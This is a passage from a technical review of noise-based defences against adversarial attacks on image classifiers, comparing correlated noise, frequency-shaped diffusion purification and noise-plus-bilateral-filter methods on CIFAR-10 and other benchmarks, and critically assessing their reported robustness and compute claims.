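where w holds the last layer's weights and the sign of h decides the class. The noise gives the score a standard deviation of s = √(wᵀΣw). Suppose that an attack can move the noise-free score by at most Δ. The attack then raises the probability of an error by at most

Δ / ( √(2π) · s )

because the density of a normal distribution never exceeds 1/(√(2π) · s). To lower the bound, training has to increase wᵀΣw, which means putting the most noise in the directions that the classifier uses to tell the classes apart.

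Correlated noise is easier to align with the weights because it can be strongest in any direction. Independent noise can be strongest only along the axes, so aligning it with the weights pushes each weight vector towards an axis. In the earlier three-weight example, correlated noise had a variance of 0.18 along (1, 1, 0), compared with 0.10 for independent noise with the same total variance, so correlation would lower the bound by about a quarter.

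The training loss is the classification loss plus a penalty on large weights in the last layer, minus ln(wᵢᵀΣwᵢ) for each class i. The last term keeps the noise from vanishing, so Eustratiadis and colleagues can train on clean images alone. They keep the dimensions of Σ small by reducing the features to 32 values for datasets with ten classes.

However, the bound limits only the gap between clean and robust accuracy, and a network can narrow that gap by becoming unreliable. Suppose the noise-free score is 1 and an attack moves it to −1. With s = 4, the noisy classifier is right 60% of the time without the attack and 40% with it. The gap is just under 20 points, as the bound requires, but the attack still makes the average score wrong. The classification loss discourages this much unreliability, but the network can also lower that loss by enlarging its features. This tends to raise Δ too,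 and nothing in the training limits Δ.

Eustratiadis and colleagues report 71.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, under PGD-10 at 8/255 with 50 averaged draws per step. Clean accuracy was 93.2%, compared with 93.3% for the undefended network. With independent noise, accuracy under attack was 55.9%, so correlation appeared to add 15.5 points, compared with the 2.7 points by which CNI beat PNI on ResNet-20.

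Several of their other results cast doubt on the 71.4%:

- Square Attack cut accuracy to 49.0% at the same radius, while PGD with 100 random restarts left 71.2%.
- Increasing the radius for that PGD attack from 1/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy only from 73.2% to 69.7%.
- Averaging the scores over ten noise draws lowered accuracy under attack to 68.8%, although averaging raised it for CNI.
- Adding adversarial training did not improve accuracy under attack.

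Square Attack, a black-box method, does more damage than the white-box attacks, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. Eustratiadis and colleagues say their network shows no such sign, but they compare the white-box attacks only with attacks that change a few pixels. Part of Square's success may come from its many queries, which give the network more chances to make a random mistake.

Their best evidence for correlated noise comes from a much simpler test. They trained linear classifiers to separate handwritten zeros from ones, and the classifier with correlated noise was more robust than the one with independent noise. PGD can find the best possible attack on a linear model, so masked gradients are unlikely to explain the difference.

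### The designers' own re-test

The same four researchers later developed a stronger attack and tested it on their own defence. Averaging over noise draws gives an accurate slope at one image, but if the loss surface is rugged, that slope may not lead anywhere useful. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, therefore also average over nearby images. Before each step, the attacker adds small Gaussian perturbations δ₁ … δₘ to the current image, computes the gradient for n noise draws at each, and moves along the mean:

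g = (1/mn) · Σᵢ Σⱼ ∇ₓ L( x + δᵢ ; ηⱼ )

They tested this attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using ResNet-18 for every defence.

| Defence | PGD, 10 steps | Smoothed PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Smoothed PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNI | 49.4% | 34.8% | 31.4% | 13.7% |
| Learn2Perturb | 56.1% | 47.2% | 20.5% | 18.2% |
| Weight-covariance alignment | 61.7% | 53.3% | 58.6% | 37.6% |

Extra attack steps caused nearly all of Learn2Perturb's loss of accuracy, which fell from 56.1% to 20.5% under 100 steps without smoothing. Against weight-covariance alignment, extra steps alone reduced accuracy by only three percentage points, and the attack needed smoothing as well. Combining the two reduced that defence's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 41.7% to 10.8%.

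The exact figures are less certain than the direction. Weight-covariance alignment starts almost ten points below its original result, and the table includes no adversarially trained network without noise. The 31.4% for PNI is hard to reconcile with Rakin and colleagues' curve on ResNet-18, where PNI stayed above plain adversarial training for up to 100 steps. Eustratiadis and colleagues report 51.6% for PNI under ten-step PGD on a WideResNet-34-10 for CIFAR-100, nearly twice the 27.3% that Nemcovsky and colleagues measured with the same kind of network.

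Even so, the 37.6% is below the 44.0% accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network under AutoAttack. Weight-covariance alignment remained the most robust of the four random defences in the re-test, but it no longer appears better than ordinary adversarial training.

### Noise modelled on the brain

Neurons in the visual cortex respond differently each time an animal sees the same picture, and their variations are correlated. Preble and colleagues build on a hypothesis, based on recordings in mice, that this variability is greatest in directions that do not matter for the task and smallest across the boundary between classes. Weight-covariance alignment does the opposite and puts the most noise across that boundary.

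Preble and colleagues measure how one layer's activations change when they alter the training images, then give the noise the same covariance as those changes. They freeze the network up to that layer and retrain the rest on clean images with the noise switched on. The table gives accuracy on Fashion-MNIST at a radius of 0.16 (about 41/255). Each noisy network has noise in the second convolutional layer, with the same average variance.

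| Attack | Correlated | Independent, unequal variances | Independent, equal variances | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| PGD | 35% | 13% | 9% | 0% |
| Square | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |

The correlations do not have to come from the attack the network will face. Noise modelled on responses to images with random Gaussian noise worked about as well as noise modelled on AutoPGD, doing three points worse at a radius of 0.04 and eight points better at 0.18. The useful correlations may therefore reflect the directions in which the network is generally sensitive.

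The shape of the noise mattered more for image changes other than attacks. Against motion blur, correlated noise modelled on blurred images gave 64% accuracy, compared with about 30% with either kind of independent noise or no noise. The benefit also transferred less than it did with attacks, as noise modelled on one kind of change usually helped little or not at all against another.

Preble and colleagues do not mention averaging gradients over noise draws when they describe their attacks, so the differences under AutoPGD may partly reflect how well each kind of noise hides the gradient. Ordinary adversarial training also did much better, with 74% accuracy under PGD at a radius of 0.10, compared with 57% for correlated noise. They present their method as a proof of concept and take the loss of clean accuracy as a sign that they have not found the ideal shape for the noise. One possible reason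 for the loss is that attacks push activations towards the boundary between classes, so noise modelled on attacks can't be small in that direction.

### Shaping noise by frequency

*MANI-Pure* (2025) shapes noise in a different sense, closer to what engineers usually mean by colored noise. It is a form of diffusion purification, which adds noise to an incoming image to drown out any adversarial change, then removes the noise with an image-generating model. Strong noise damages the image's broad, low-frequency shapes, but weak noise leaves the fine, high-frequency changes that attacks tend to make.

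*MANI-Pure* varies the strength of the noise according to the image's frequency spectrum, adding more at frequencies where adversarial perturbations are likely. A second component constrains the frequencies of the cleaned image. *MANI-Pure* derives the shape of its noise from each image, whereas CNI learns the correlations in its noise from the training loss.

### Noise followed by a filter

Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs*, use untrained noise. They add independent Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.032 (a standard deviation of about 46/255) to every pixel value, then apply a bilateral filter repeatedly, 10 or 20 times in training and up to 100 times in use. The filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, giving more weight to pixels that are close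 by and similar in colour. This smooths flat areas but keeps edges sharp.

The argument for combining noise with a filter is geometric. If the adversarial examples around an image form thin filaments, noise will usually move an attacked image out of them. If they form a large cluster near the edge of the allowed radius, noise is less useful, but a filter can pull the image back towards its original. The combination should therefore stop attacks that get past either method alone. The analysis assumes an ideal filter that leaves unaltered images unchanged, which no real filter does.

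They first tested the idea on a small network without adversarial training, at about 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | AutoPGD, 10 steps | PGD, 50 steps, two draws averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Filter | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |

Combining the two methods produced a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains, which is what "supralinear" refers to. But the longer attack with averaging roughly halved the accuracy of both noisy networks. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, adding the filter improved accuracy under the averaged attack by only one point over noise alone.

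They then combined the noise and filter with adversarial training on large networks, using extra training images from a diffusion model. The last column gives results for AutoAttack with averaged gradients, which applies only to the noisy networks. The figures for the last two networks without noise come from earlier work.

| Network | Noise and filter | Epochs | Generated images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Averaged AutoAttack |
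|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-4 | No | 400 | 1 million | 87.44% | 58.28% | – |
| WideResNet-28-4 | Yes | 400 | 1 million | 86.32% | 67.24% | 62.36% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | No | 2,400 | 20 million | 90.12% | 64.40% | – |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Yes | 2,400 | 20 million | 90.52% | 73.08% | 70.9% |
| WideResNet-82-12 | No | 3,000 | 150 million | 93.04% | 71.41% | – |
| WideResNet-82-12 | Yes | 3,000 | 50 million | 90.12% | 74.32% | 73.00% |
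| WideResNet-94-16 | No | 10,000 | 500 million | 93.68% | 73.71% | – |

Stalder and colleagues claim second place under AutoAttack and third place overall among the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. The second-place claim depends on the 74.32% accuracy measured with standard AutoAttack. With averaging, accuracy was 73.00%, 0.7 points below that of the largest noise-free network. They trained each large network only once because of the computation required, so differences this small are uncertain.

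Averaging gradients also reduced the benefit of the noise and filter, from 9.0 to 4.1 points on the smallest network and from 2.9 to 1.6 on WideResNet-82-12. The second comparison may understate the benefit, because the noisy network had only a third as many generated images. Unlike the PNI networks that Popovic and colleagues tested, these networks remained more robust than their noise-free counterparts when the attacker averaged gradients.

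To check for masked gradients, Stalder and colleagues designed an attack that skips the noise and computes gradients through the filter alone. Under this attack, the noise and filter still gave a gain of at least 5.5 points at the usual radius on the two smaller architectures. At larger radii the gain was much smaller than under other attacks, and they suspect that the filter masks gradients there. The attack uses the filtered noise-free image, which they say is the true average of the filtered noisy images. This would be true for a linear filter, but the bilateral filter's weights depend on the noisy colours, so the attack relies on an approximation and may miss some adversarial examples.

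### The claimed saving in computation

The claim that the method needs only about 35% of the training computation seems to come from two trend lines. Stalder and colleagues fit AutoAttack accuracy as 4.21 · ln F − 14.98 for earlier models and 3.25 · ln F + 8.53 for their own, where F is the training computation. By these fits, their models reach accuracies of 73% to 74% with 35% to 37% of the computation that earlier models need. If their largest network is counted as 73.00% accurate instead of 74.32%, it needs about half the computation of an equally accurate earlier model.

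The noisy WideResNet-82-12 has about half the weights of WideResNet-94-16 and trained for 30% as many epochs, so it needed roughly 15% of the computation. Its accuracy was slightly lower under the averaged attack and 3.6 points lower on clean images. But the noise-free WideResNet-82-12 saved as much computation and reached 71.41%, so most of the saving comes from using a smaller network for fewer epochs. Training the noisy version still took about 20 days on eight graphics processors.

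At inference, the noise and filter add almost no computation. A hundred filter passes take less than 0.1% of the computation of one pass through the largest noisy network, and the defence does not need to take a vote over multiple predictions.

### Where the older figures stand now

In June 2026, Stalder and colleagues gave 73.71% as the best published AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, excluding models modified after training. That result comes from WideResNet-94-16, which uses no noise when it classifies an image. It is 13 points above the best smoothed CNI result of 60.54%, even though CNI was tested against only seven PGD steps. Stalder and colleagues' claim of second place implies that at least one modified model scores above 74.32% under standard AutoAttack.

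Much of that difference comes from network size and the amount of training data. Researchers have tested several of these methods on WideResNet-28-4, which allows a closer comparison.

| Method on WideResNet-28-4 | Attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| PNI | PGD-10 | 53.34% |
| CNI | PGD-10 | 55.76% |
| CNI work with smoothing, 2023 | PGD-10 | 60.3% |
| Adversarial training with a million generated images | AutoAttack | 58.28% |
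| The same, with noise and filter | Averaged AutoAttack | 62.36% |

Adversarial training with generated images and no noise was more accurate under AutoAttack than single-pass CNI was under the much weaker PGD-10. It also had higher clean accuracy (87.4% versus 84.4%). Adding a filter and fixed-strength noise raised accuracy by another four points under an attack that averages over the noise. Nobody has reported how trained or correlated noise performs in the same setting.
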